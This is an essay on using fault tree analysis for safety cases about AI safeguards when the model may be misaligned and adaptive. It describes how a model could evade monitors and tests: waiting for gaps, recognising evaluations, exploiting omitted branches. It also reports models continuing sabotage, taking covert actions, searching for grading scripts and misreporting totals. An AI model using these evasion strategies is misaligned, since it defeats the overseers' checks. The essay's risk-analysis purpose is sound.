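# Fault tree analysis of AI safeguards when the model may work against them

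## How a fault tree works and what it assumes

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a system can fail and how likely the failure is. An analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, such as a reactor getting no cooling water, and reasons backwards through its causes until they are simple enough to count, like a pump not starting or a valve sticking shut. The fault tree is the diagram of this reasoning. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have used fault trees for decades in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the estimation of accident probabilities, and some researchers now want to apply the same approach to artificial intelligence.

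Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault tree analysis in 1962, on the launch control system of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile (Rausand, 2005). Boeing improved the method, and the analysts behind the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), a US assessment of nuclear plants, extended it. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation early in the Apollo project gave such a low chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The standard text is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written to accompany a course that more than 200 NRC staff and contractors had taken since 1975. Most of what follows comes from it.

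### Events and gates

The top event is the unwanted outcome at the head of the tree. Vesely and colleagues advise against choosing one so general that the analysis becomes unmanageable, or so specific that the analyst loses the broad view. For the Minuteman missile, engineers drew only three trees, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch, and found that these led them to examine the whole system.

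The failures at the bottom of the tree are called basic events. The analyst gives each one a probability and does not break it down further, usually because records exist for components of that kind but not for their parts.

Gates connect the levels of a fault tree. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens. For example, a valve may be closed when it should be open because the hardware failed, someone made an error, or a test required it. Each of these lower events is the upper event with its cause specified. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, and together they cause it. For example, a plant loses its on-site direct-current power only if the battery and both diesel generators fail. Fault trees use AND gates to represent redundancy.

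The "No Miracles" rule forbids analysts to count on a lucky breakdown. If a component would pass a fault along by working normally, they must assume that it works normally. Otherwise they have a good deal of discretion. A tree covers one top event and only the faults that the analyst judges credible, so a cause that nobody thought of has no branch and adds nothing to the total.

### Minimal cut sets

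After building the tree, the analyst reduces it to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed.

Vesely and colleagues show the reduction on a small pumping system. Water flows from a source through two parallel pumps, either of which is enough, and then through a single valve into a reactor. The top event $T$ is "no flow of water to reactor". Let $A$ and $B$ stand for the failures of the two pumps and $C$ for the valve failing closed, and read "+" as "or" and "·" as "and". A tree for this system might give

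$$T = (A + B + C)\cdot(C + A\cdot B).$$

Multiplying out produces six terms, among them $A\cdot C$, $B\cdot C$ and $A\cdot B\cdot C$. Every term that contains $C$ along with something else is redundant, since $C$ alone already stops the water. Striking these out, and the duplicates, leaves

$$T = C + A\cdot B.$$

So the reactor loses its water if the valve fails or if both pumps fail. That is easy to see from a sketch of the pipes, but in a plant with hundreds of components, the same algebra, usually done by computer, can find combinations of failures that the designers had not noticed. It also checks a common design rule, that no single component's failure may bring down the system. A design meets this rule exactly when its tree has no cut set with only one member.

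### From logic to a number

Two rules turn the cut sets into a probability. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

If the events are independent, meaning that one has no influence on the other, the second factor is $P(B)$ and the analyst multiplies $P(A)$ by $P(B)$. The chance that at least one of two events happens is $P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$. When the probabilities are small, the last term is tiny, so analysts usually drop it and add up the probabilities of the cut sets, which is called the rare-event approximation. According to Vesely and colleagues, the result is within about ten per cent of the true value when each probability is below 0.1, and any error slightly overstates the chance of failure.

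Suppose each pump fails to start once in a thousand demands, the WASH-1400 figure, and the valve sticks shut once in ten thousand. Two independent pumps then fail together with probability $10^{-6}$, the valve contributes $10^{-4}$, and the probability of the top event is about $1.01 \times 10^{-4}$. Nearly all the risk comes from the valve, so a third pump would barely reduce it. Analysts value knowing which component dominates the risk more than they value the total. The handbook says that precision beyond the order of magnitude "is not required (and is not believed!)".

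Large trees have many cut sets, and computing time rises steeply with the number of events allowed in each. Even a pressure tank with a pump, a few relays and a timer has 29 in the handbook's detailed tree, five with one event and 24 with two. Analysts therefore often keep only the cut sets with one or two events, perhaps three. If every component fails with probability $10^{-3}$, a pair of failures has probability $10^{-6}$ and a triple $10^{-9}$, so leaving out the triples has a negligible effect on the result.

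That reasoning holds only if the failures are independent. Vesely and colleagues call independence an "optimal condition" and warn that the true probabilities of cut sets with two or more members may be much higher than the calculated ones. They advise looking selectively at larger cut sets whose members could all fail from one cause. A system that depends on several safeguards in a row has no single-member cut sets. For such systems, they regard the calculated figure as a measure of what the design could achieve, which is useful for comparing designs but a poor estimate of how often the system will actually fail.

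### Three safeguards around an AI model

A fault tree usually serves as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers in aerospace and healthcare start a safety case early in a design, revise it as the system changes and present it to a regulator for approval. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, stress that the argument depends on the use, so the same humanoid robot needs different arguments in a care home and in a factory. They also discuss a proposal to write safety cases for advanced AI, in which a developer might argue that the model is incapable of catastrophe, that it is trustworthy, or that control measures around it would stop a harmful act. A fault tree fits most naturally in the last of these arguments, which concerns safeguards and how they fail.

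In this example, a company runs an AI model that can act on computer systems. The top event is "a harmful action by the model takes effect". For that to happen, the model must attempt a harmful action, and three safeguards (measures meant to stop such actions) must all fail.

| Basic event | Symbol | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempts a harmful action | $A$ | left open |
| Pre-release testing did not expose the behaviour | $F_1$ | 0.1 |
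| The monitor on the model's actions raises no alarm | $F_2$ | 0.1 |
| The restriction on access does not block the action | $F_3$ | 0.1 |

A single AND gate joins the four events, and the tree has one minimal cut set, $A\cdot F_1\cdot F_2\cdot F_3$. By the No Miracles rule, an attempt that gets past all three safeguards takes effect; the analyst may not hope that the model will bungle it. The 0.1 beside each safeguard is its miss rate, the share of harmful actions that it fails to stop. The joint miss rate is the share that every safeguard fails to stop, and if the three are independent it is

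$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or one attempt in a thousand.

The numbers are invented, but a miss rate of 0.1 is not especially pessimistic. McDermid and colleagues observe that evaluations of AI models report success rates in the tens of per cent for "jailbreaks", prompts that talk a model out of its rules, while conventional safety engineering may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer. Multiplying the probabilities seems to close that gap, which makes the argument attractive to developers. If the model attempts harm in one operation out of a thousand, and three safeguards each miss a tenth of what they should catch, the tree gives the top event a probability of one in a million operations.

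A fault tree needs an OR gate when a safeguard can fail for more than one reason. The monitor might raise no alarm because no record of the action reaches it (say with probability 0.04), or because the record arrives and the monitor classifies it as harmless (0.06). The single cut set then splits into two, with probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0006 per attempt. The rare-event approximation adds these to give 0.001 again, while the exact figure is 0.000976 if the two causes are independent. Repeated attempts matter far more than this correction. If each attempt has an independent 0.001 chance of taking effect, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent over a hundred attempts and about 63 per cent over a thousand.

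All these cut sets have four members. In a larger tree, an analyst who kept only singles, pairs and triples would throw them out.

### What the figure of 0.001 takes for granted

Every probability in the table is meant as a frequency, the limit that the ratio of failures to trials approaches as a trial is repeated many times. This works well enough for pumps and relays because plants have run thousands of them and kept records. The handbook's analyst treats each component as failing either at a constant rate per hour or with a constant chance per demand. The tree for the AI model uses the per-demand version, in which each attempted harmful action is a demand on the safeguards and each safeguard has the same chance of missing it every time. To estimate that chance for the monitor, someone must be able to test it on a large, representative set of harmful actions and count how many it misses.

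The calculation depends most on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. The joint miss rate is $P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\,P(F_3 \mid F_1 \text{ and } F_2)$, and the analyst has replaced both conditional probabilities with 0.1. Fault trees do not require this. Where one failure alters the chances of another, Vesely and colleagues tell the analyst to write the second event as "B given the occurrence of A" and find a probability for that. Engineers also have separate models for common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause. In the limiting case Vesely and colleagues give, $B$ always happens when $A$ does, so the chance of both is the chance of $A$. For the three safeguards that limit is 0.1, a hundred times the product. The sums for a hundred and a thousand attempts also assume that attempts are independent of one another. This does not hold for testing,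 because testers either exposed the behaviour before release or did not, and that result applies to every later attempt of the same kind.

An analyst who uses the table also assumes that miss rates measured in tests hold in use. Engineers call it a primary failure when a tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld, and a secondary failure when it bursts above that pressure, in conditions it was not qualified for. A failure rate measured under qualified conditions is weak evidence about the rate under other conditions. The monitor's miss rate of 0.1 was measured on harmful actions that its testers thought to try, so it applies in use only to the extent that the model's own harmful actions resemble those.

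Fault tree analysis also assumes that the components do not respond to the analysis, though engineers seldom need to state this. A valve cannot find out which of its neighbours is weakest and wait for that one to fail. The people in the handbook's trees are there because they make mistakes, such as miscalibrating every sensor or closing the wrong valve during maintenance. The handbook mentions hostility briefly in its examples of top events, where Vesely and colleagues suggest that an analyst of submarine losses might separate "failure under hostile attack" from "failure under routine operation". This separation is harder to make with an AI model, because the possible attacker is part of the system in its routine operation. McDermid and colleagues touch on the difficulty when they discuss safety cases that rely on one AI system to vouch for another. They write that such arguments look especially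 prone to shared failures, above all if the model has learnt to "game" its evaluation.

A misaligned model is an AI model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. An adaptive adversary learns about the safeguards and chooses its actions accordingly. A model can be misaligned without being adaptive: it may pursue a wrong aim clumsily, without knowing about the tests or the monitor, and a fault tree might describe that case fairly well. It is harder to say whether a fault tree can support a claim about the safeguards on a model that is both, and what an analyst would have to change in the tree, or give up in the claim, to make the safety case sound.

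## What goes wrong when the failing part chooses its failures

If the model in the example is both misaligned and adaptive, the fault tree keeps its shape, but its numbers are wrong because each rests on an assumption that suits pumps and valves. How wrong a number is depends largely on what the model knows. A misaligned model may not adapt at all, may adapt on partial information, or may know every safeguard. The probabilities in the calculations below were chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any real system.

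### One cause behind several misses

Say that 99 per cent of the harmful actions a model attempts are ordinary errors, and that each safeguard has a miss rate of 0.0919 on them. In the other 1 per cent the model deliberately steers around the safeguards, and each has a miss rate of 0.9. Anyone who measures one safeguard at a time finds

$$0.99 \times 0.0919 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 0.1,$$

which is the miss rate in the original table. If the safeguards fail independently within each kind of action, the joint miss rate is

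$$0.99 \times 0.0919^3 + 0.01 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.0008 + 0.0073 = 0.0081.$$

This joint miss rate is eight times the 0.001 calculated by assuming that the safeguards fail independently. For deliberate actions alone, the rate is 0.729, so nearly three in four take effect. Deliberate actions are one in a hundred attempts but account for nine in ten of those that take effect.

The conditional probabilities show where the simple product goes wrong. If testing misses an action, the chance that the monitor also misses it is 0.165 instead of 0.1, because the first miss is a sign that the action may be deliberate. If both miss it, the chance that the access restriction also fails is 0.49.

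More safeguards of the same kind help much less than the tree suggests. If failures were independent, a fourth safeguard with a miss rate of 0.1 would divide the joint miss rate by ten. Here, if the model can steer around the fourth as easily as the others, the joint miss rate falls only from 0.0081 to 0.0066. A crude safeguard that missed half of all harmful actions, deliberate or not, would lower it to 0.0040, because the model could not raise that safeguard's miss rate.

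Testers could overlook all this if their test set contains only ordinary errors. They would measure a miss rate of 0.092 for each safeguard and 0.0008 for all three together, and the joint rate would be about a tenth of the true figure. Running the safeguards together on this test set would not reveal the dependence, because the set lacks the actions that would show it.

Safety engineers routinely look for common-cause failures. McDermid and colleagues list them beside common-mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) presents a software tool that treats all faults as independent except those the user assigns to a common cause, such as an engine burst whose debris damages several parts of an aircraft. An analyst could enter "the model steers around the safeguards" as such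 a cause, but unlike debris, an adaptive model can look for a way to disable as many safeguards as possible.

Safeguards can also share a weakness that nobody is exploiting. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reviews several techniques for making models behave as intended and argues that some may fail under the same conditions. The analysis is theoretical, and the paper describes it as exploratory. If the argument is right, misses would be correlated even for a misaligned model that knew nothing about its safeguards, but the strength of that correlation would have to be measured.

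### Waiting for a gap

The joint miss rate is a share of attempts, and a model that can tell when the safeguards will fail need not make any other attempts. Let all three safeguards fail together on 0.1 per cent of occasions, let the occasions be independent, and let the model recognise such a gap whenever one opens. The chance that at least one usable gap opens in $n$ occasions is

$$1 - 0.999^n,$$

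which is 9.5 per cent for 100 occasions and 63 per cent for 1,000.

These chances are the same as for a model that attempts harm every time, but the two models leave different evidence. A model that tries every time is blocked about 999 times for each success. If the developer withdraws it after the first blocked attempt, its chance of ever succeeding is about 0.1 per cent. A model that waits is never blocked, so it gives the developer no reason to withdraw it. Over 1,000 occasions, it is more than 600 times as likely to succeed as the model withdrawn after its first block.

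All the waiting model's attempts succeed, so for this model 0.001 is the frequency of its opportunities, not a joint miss rate. The analyst also needs the number of occasions, which the tree does not contain and which may run to millions for a widely used model. Waiting requires no patience or memory, because the model can apply the same policy in each session separately, acting only if nothing will catch it.

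Both assumptions behind the 63 per cent are open to question. Gaps may persist from one occasion to the next. If the monitor is permanently broken in one deployment in a thousand and always works in the rest, the chance of a gap in a single deployment is 0.1 per cent, whether the model has one occasion or a thousand. It is also doubtful that a model would recognise every gap and never mistake a sound safeguard for a broken one. A model that acts on that mistake will sometimes get caught.

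### One disposition in many copies

The table left open the probability of event $A$, that the model attempts a harmful action. A failure rate, which an engineer would use for a pump, is a poor fit because a developer may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weights (the numbers that training produced). Someone who puts the chance of misalignment at 1 per cent is uncertain about a single event, the outcome of training, which is the same for every copy.

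If each of 1,000 copies has a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned and their dispositions are independent, the analyst would expect about ten misaligned copies, and the chance of having none is 0.004 per cent. If the copies share a disposition, there is a 99 per cent chance that none is misaligned and a 1 per cent chance that all of them are, so the expected number is still ten. If the harm adds up copy by copy, the expected harm is also the same, and the difference matters only to someone who cares about the worst case.

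Whether copies share a disposition matters more when one copy checks another. If each copy independently had a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance that both the worker and its reviewer are misaligned would be 0.01 per cent, but with a shared disposition it is 1 per cent, the same as for the worker alone. Sharing also matters if many copies acting together could do damage that ten could not. But a shared disposition helps the developer in one way, because finding misalignment in one copy means finding it in all of them.

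Operating experience lowers the 1 per cent probability of misalignment only if a misaligned model would sometimes misbehave visibly. Pumps always meet the equivalent condition. If a misaligned model would visibly misbehave in one session out of a thousand, a thousand clean sessions lower the probability to about 0.4 per cent, and a million lower it to practically nothing. If it would misbehave only when a gap opened, and leave no trace, the sessions would look clean whether or not the model was misaligned, and the probability would stay at 1 per cent.

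"All or none" describes the disposition that copies share, but they may still act differently because of chance or because their circumstances differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives some evidence of this. It reports tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, placed models partway through a research task in which they had apparently already begun to sabotage AI safety research. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 runs, and Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, did so in 13.6 per cent of its runs, although all the runs of each model used the same weights. For a fault tree, this suggests a probability of misalignment common to all copies and, beneath it, a rate of attempts for each copy if the model is misaligned.

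### Tests that the model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and not in real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so in the written reasoning that many models produce before answering, and acting on it. A miss rate measured in tests is unreliable only if the model acts on what it recognises, but researchers find it easier to measure whether the model recognises a test or says so.

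In the example, testing is itself a safeguard, with a miss rate of 0.1. Let $r$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, and assume that it behaves perfectly in those. The miss rate of testing is then

$$r + (1 - r) \times 0.1,$$

or 0.28 if the model recognises a fifth of the tests and 0.955 if it recognises 95 per cent. With the other two safeguards unchanged, the joint miss rate rises from 0.001 to 0.0028 or 0.0096. At the higher figure testing hardly counts as a safeguard.

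In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured a rise in test awareness within a single training run. They examined a version of OpenAI's o3 model during a stretch of training aimed at its capabilities. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent, as OpenAI restated the result in a follow-up post of March 2026. This happened before any safety training, and the training tasks included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the rate of such remarks stayed at zero. In a talk on the results, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) asked how far anyone could trust results from the remaining 80 per cent of tests, since a model might recognise a test and not mention it.

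Measurements from 2026 suggest that newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. One weakness of the measure is that the style of whichever model had written the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in judgements, which the researchers had to correct for.

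In a harder test for the Opus 5 system card, AISI asked the models to tell real deployment data from synthetic reproductions of it, shown in pairs. Opus 5 was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for Mythos 5, 86 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 72 per cent for Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026.

These figures probably overstate the models' awareness in an ordinary test, because the researchers asked the models directly. Li and colleagues therefore regard their own scores as an upper bound. Counting the times models mention being tested in their written reasoning, by contrast, gives too low a figure. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 identified 80 per cent of tests, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. A developer who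 tracked only these mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

Whether models act on this awareness is less clear. The best evidence is an experiment on o3 reported in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When the researchers removed the passages of reasoning where the model took the scenario for a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Anthropic similarly found "moderate increases in misaligned behavior" when it suppressed an internal representation linked to tests in Opus 4.6, according to a passage of the model's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

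Other work has found small effects or none. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Sheshadri and colleagues found a gap of more than 1 per cent between models' compliance in the two settings in only five of 25 models, and that Knecht and colleagues found that remarks about being tested have limited effect on behaviour. The OpenAI post itself reports that o3's rate of misaligned actions often changed little as its reasoning about tests and oversight increased.

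The formula above therefore assumes too much for o3. Recognising a test suppressed a little under half of its covert actions, and at a rate of 13.2 per cent a tester running a few hundred scenarios would still have seen dozens of them. Tests of o3 therefore give a biased estimate that an analyst could correct. The formula fits a model that misbehaves rarely and hides it well, and ordinary tests cannot rule out that a given model is like that. AISI drew this conclusion about its own results, writing that it "cannot be confident" that good performance in its tests is representative of deployment, because it is unclear whether models can act on their awareness of being tested without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that went further and declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model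 appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Tests also supply the miss rates of the other two safeguards. The model's awareness of being tested matters less here, because testers can tell the model to attack and count how often the monitor misses the attempt, rather than wait for it to misbehave unprompted. O'Brien similarly notes that awareness is much less central to tests of whether an oversight arrangement can contain a model. The remaining risk is that the model holds back. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in 850 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities, flagged 18 as odd, and found no sign that underperformance had affected the results. That search covered biology, cyber and AI research tasks, and a capable model might hide its lack of effort.

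### Rare combinations and missing branches

An average miss rate describes an adversary that chooses its attacks at random. SHADE-Arena, one of Anthropic's tests of monitors, has 24 tasks in which testers instruct the model to complete a harmful side task without looking suspicious. Opus 5 succeeded in about 4 to 5 per cent of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and the successes came mainly from a few tasks. Anthropic does not publish the exact distribution, but the average would be the same if the monitor missed about half the attempts in two of the tasks and none in the other 22. A model that knew which two tasks those were, and could choose its task, would go undetected in about half its attempts.

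The usual way to simplify a fault tree, discarding the least probable cut sets, fails in a similar way. Suppose a tree has one minimal cut set of two events and a hundred minimal cut sets of three, and each event independently has a probability of $10^{-3}$. The pair contributes $10^{-6}$ and the triples together contribute $10^{-7}$, so discarding the triples omits about a tenth of the total. That is reasonable when the events happen by chance. But a model that can cause the events itself only has to do three things instead of two, and it has a hundred ways to do them. If the developer strengthens the safeguards in the pair because the pair dominates the calculated risk, one of the discarded triples may become the easiest route to failure.

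The model may also find a route that is not in the tree. An omitted route that a random attempt would hit once in 10,000 times raises the joint miss rate from 0.001 to 0.0011, a change well within the error of most inputs. A model that discovers the route can use it every time, so the joint miss rate for its attempts approaches 1. Models do explore their surroundings in ways their testers have not anticipated. Hobbhahn describes a version of o3 from late in its training run regularly searching its working files for the script that would grade it, and says he had not predicted such behaviour for that year. A tree that covered only the assigned task would have had no branch for this search.

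### Three grades of adversary

These losses do not all arise together, and a developer who can show that a model knows little about its safeguards can keep more of the original calculation. The effect of the model's knowledge is easiest to see in the waiting example. Suppose the joint gap again opens on 0.1 per cent of occasions, and the developer withdraws the model after its first blocked attempt.

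A model that does not adapt attempts harm at random, and its first attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 per cent. A model with partial information might spot nine out of ten gaps in the safeguards and mistake one sound occasion in a hundred for a gap. In a million occasions, 1,000 of them gaps, it would identify 900 real gaps and 9,990 false ones, so its first attempt would succeed with probability of about 8 per cent. A model that knows the state of every safeguard attempts harm only when a gap is open, so its first attempt succeeds.

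| What the model knows | First attempt succeeds | A success within 1,000 occasions | Assumptions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it does not adapt | 0.1% | 0.1% | Copies have independent dispositions |
| Part of the safeguards | 8% | 8% | Also, to some extent: independent misses, random timing, tests that match use |
| All the safeguards | 100% | 63% | Also: rare cut sets do not matter |

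If the model does not adapt, miss rates measured on a representative set of its actions also hold in use, and the analyst can measure any weakness the safeguards share and include it. The main correction is to treat the disposition of all the copies as one event. For a model with partial information, the figures depend heavily on how often it mistakes a sound occasion for a gap. If it did so on one sound occasion in a thousand, instead of one in a hundred, its first attempt would succeed 47 per cent of the time. This adversary does get caught, though, and the developer can learn something about what it believes from each blocked attempt. A fully informed adversary, which might even have read the risk analysis, gives no such warning. Branches omitted from the fault tree are a danger even when the model has only partial information, since it can discover one by exploring without knowing the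 rest.

What developers have published about current models fits the lower two grades. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Opus 5 caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. The company judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, and it found no malicious actions or evasion of oversight. OpenAI's post describes models that reason about graders and monitors, often wrongly. It cites an observation by METR, another testing organisation, that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred it was in a test but named the wrong organisation as the test's author. In samples of real traffic, OpenAI found reasoning about oversight or reward in about 0.01 per cent of internal coding conversations and 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT turns. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the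 actual deployment environment.

Anthropic's interpretability research suggests that a model's written reasoning can leave out such guesses. Researchers used a tool to translate the internal activity of a version of Opus 5 from earlier in training into short descriptions. While the model was auditing expenses, the tool produced phrases about a grader who might be lenient, although neither the prompt nor the model's visible reasoning mentioned a grader. The model then reported a total that counted one receipt twice. The tool's descriptions are themselves interpretations, so this evidence is only suggestive.

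A developer who catches a model guessing badly may therefore be able to place it in the table with some confidence. A model with a clean record is harder to place, because it might not be misaligned, or it might be misaligned and know all the safeguards but not yet have found a gap.

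## Whether an adversary's choices can be treated as probabilities

Event $A$ in the fault tree, the model's attempt at a harmful action, still has no probability. A misaligned model that attempts harm has chosen to do so, and it is not obvious that a choice can have a probability the way a pump's failure does. Terrorism analysts in the United States argued over this question between 2008 and 2011. None of them wrote about AI, so the comparisons with AI models below are extrapolations from their arguments.

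### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of the risk from 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. It used an event tree, which, unlike a fault tree, works forwards from a first event to what might follow. Some of the tree's 18 stages were decisions by the terrorists, and experts gave these decisions probabilities just as they did for chance events.

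The National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific matters, reviewed the assessment at the department's request and reported in 2008. Its committee found mathematical errors and needless complexity, and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected them. The committee's most basic objection was that the department based its probabilities on past events, although terrorists plan ahead and keep adjusting their tactics to exploit any weakness in the defences. It argued that for decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary will choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

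The committee thought probability theory was suited to the task and saw no need for an alternative. It also accepted that experts could judge an adversary's decisions if they considered everything that affects them, such as his resources and technology, though it called this a daunting task. It criticised DHS for relying on such judgements alone.

Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and colleagues (2010) defended the use of expert probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what the assessor knows at present, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between a terrorist attack and a natural hazard or an engineering failure. An analyst who gives an attack a probability of 0.2 is expressing their own uncertainty, not claiming that the terrorist will choose at random, and can take into account anything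 known about the terrorist's aims, skills and planning. Ezell and colleagues proposed expected loss as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, which other tools could supplement.

A practical argument also supports their position. The department must divide its budget among threats whether or not anyone writes down a probability. If the division makes sense only when one attack is much more likely than another, it contains an unstated estimate. Similarly, a company that releases an AI model has in effect judged that the model is unlikely enough to attempt harm, or its safeguards good enough, for the risk to be acceptable. If the company writes that judgement down as a number, other people can dispute it.

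### Forecasts that the attacker reads

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with a series of small examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed. He carries out the third, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely have a probability of zero. The same would happen if the experts had ranked the attacks in any other order. Brown and Cox call such a ranking self-defeating.

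A ranking can also be self-fulfilling. If the attacker has little idea which attack would work and attempts the one that the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed, the experts' top-ranked attack is the one that happens, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The experts might have given identical estimates in both examples. The risk differs because the attacker's decision rule differs, and the estimates do not include that rule.

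Both examples require the attacker to know the defender's analysis. A defender who knew the attacker's rule could make a correct forecast and keep it secret. The examples therefore show that a forecast may stop being true when the person it concerns reads it, not that choices lack probabilities. Secrecy is hard to maintain for national defences because the spending is too large to hide. It may also be hard to maintain for an AI model, because developers write safety cases to show to other people, and a published one could end up in the training data of later models. A list of the safeguards in order of weakness would then be a self-fulfilling forecast for a model that believed it.

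In an example from Brown and Cox, similar to the waiting calculation in the previous section, an attacker strikes only on days when his chance of success is at least $p$. A patient attacker sets $p$ near 1, so he waits longer and is more likely to succeed when he strikes. The "probability that the attack succeeds, given that it occurs" therefore has no definite value until the analyst specifies $p$, which describes the attacker, not the target.

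### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

That phrase comes from the formula that Ezell and colleagues supported:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}.$$

The formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence defines threat as the probability of an attack, vulnerability as the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence as the loss if it succeeds. Cox criticised the formula in a 2008 paper. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a reply to a letter from Ezell and Collins, summarises the main objection that the three factors may be correlated, and that leaving out the correlations can reverse the formula's ranking of targets.

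In a simple example, one target is weak on half of all days. An attack succeeds with probability 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on the others. The attacker can tell the days apart and strikes on every weak day and no other. An analyst who averages over days multiplies a threat of 0.5 by a vulnerability of 0.5 and gets 0.25. A second target is attacked on 60 per cent of days, and half of those attacks succeed regardless of the day, so its product is 0.30. The analyst therefore ranks the second target as riskier, but the first suffers a successful attack on 45 per cent of days and the second on 30 per cent.

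Strictly, the formula is only the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, and it gives the right answer here if the analyst sets the first target's vulnerability at 0.9. The error comes from measuring vulnerability without considering when attackers strike. The fault tree for the AI model is prone to the same error when its miss rates come from tests.

Good records of real attacks do not remove the difficulty either. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who has recorded about 2,100 attacks of two types, A and B, and can strengthen the defences against only one type. Some of the attackers are elite and the rest are ordinary, which the attackers know but the defender does not.

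| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers (what the defender sees) | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B attacks are about twice as likely to succeed as type A attacks, for elite and ordinary attackers alike. In the totals, type A looks about four times as likely to succeed. This is only because the elite attackers have mostly used it, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. A defender who relies on the totals strengthens the defences against type A and expects the success rate to fall as attackers switch to type B. But when the elite attackers switch, their success rate nearly doubles.

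An AI developer could make the same mistake by pooling test results from strong and weak models. If it mostly used its strongest model to test one safeguard and its weakest to test another, the first would appear to have the higher miss rate even if every model could evade the second more easily. Unlike the defender in the example, the developer knows which model made each attempt, so it can separate the results.

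### Two targets and an attacker who does research

Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the whole problem. In Brown and Cox's longest example, the attacker never sees the defender's analysis, but before he acts he can learn something the defender does not know.

The attacker can make one attack, on target A or target B. Both sides know that an attack on A would succeed with probability 0.3 and an attack on B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts deaths to 200,000 at either target. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he picks the target with the better chance. A conventional analyst therefore assigns an attack on B a probability of 1 and recommends putting all the protection on B.

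Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would succeed. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and attacks B. With probability 0.4 he learns that it would fail and attacks A instead, where he still has a 0.3 chance. Defending B alone saves, in expectation,

$$0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000 \text{ lives},$$

and protecting both targets lightly saves

$$0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000.$$

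The defender's estimates of 0.3 and 0.6 were correct. They led to the wrong defence because the defender used them to predict the choice of an adversary who would know more by the time he chose.

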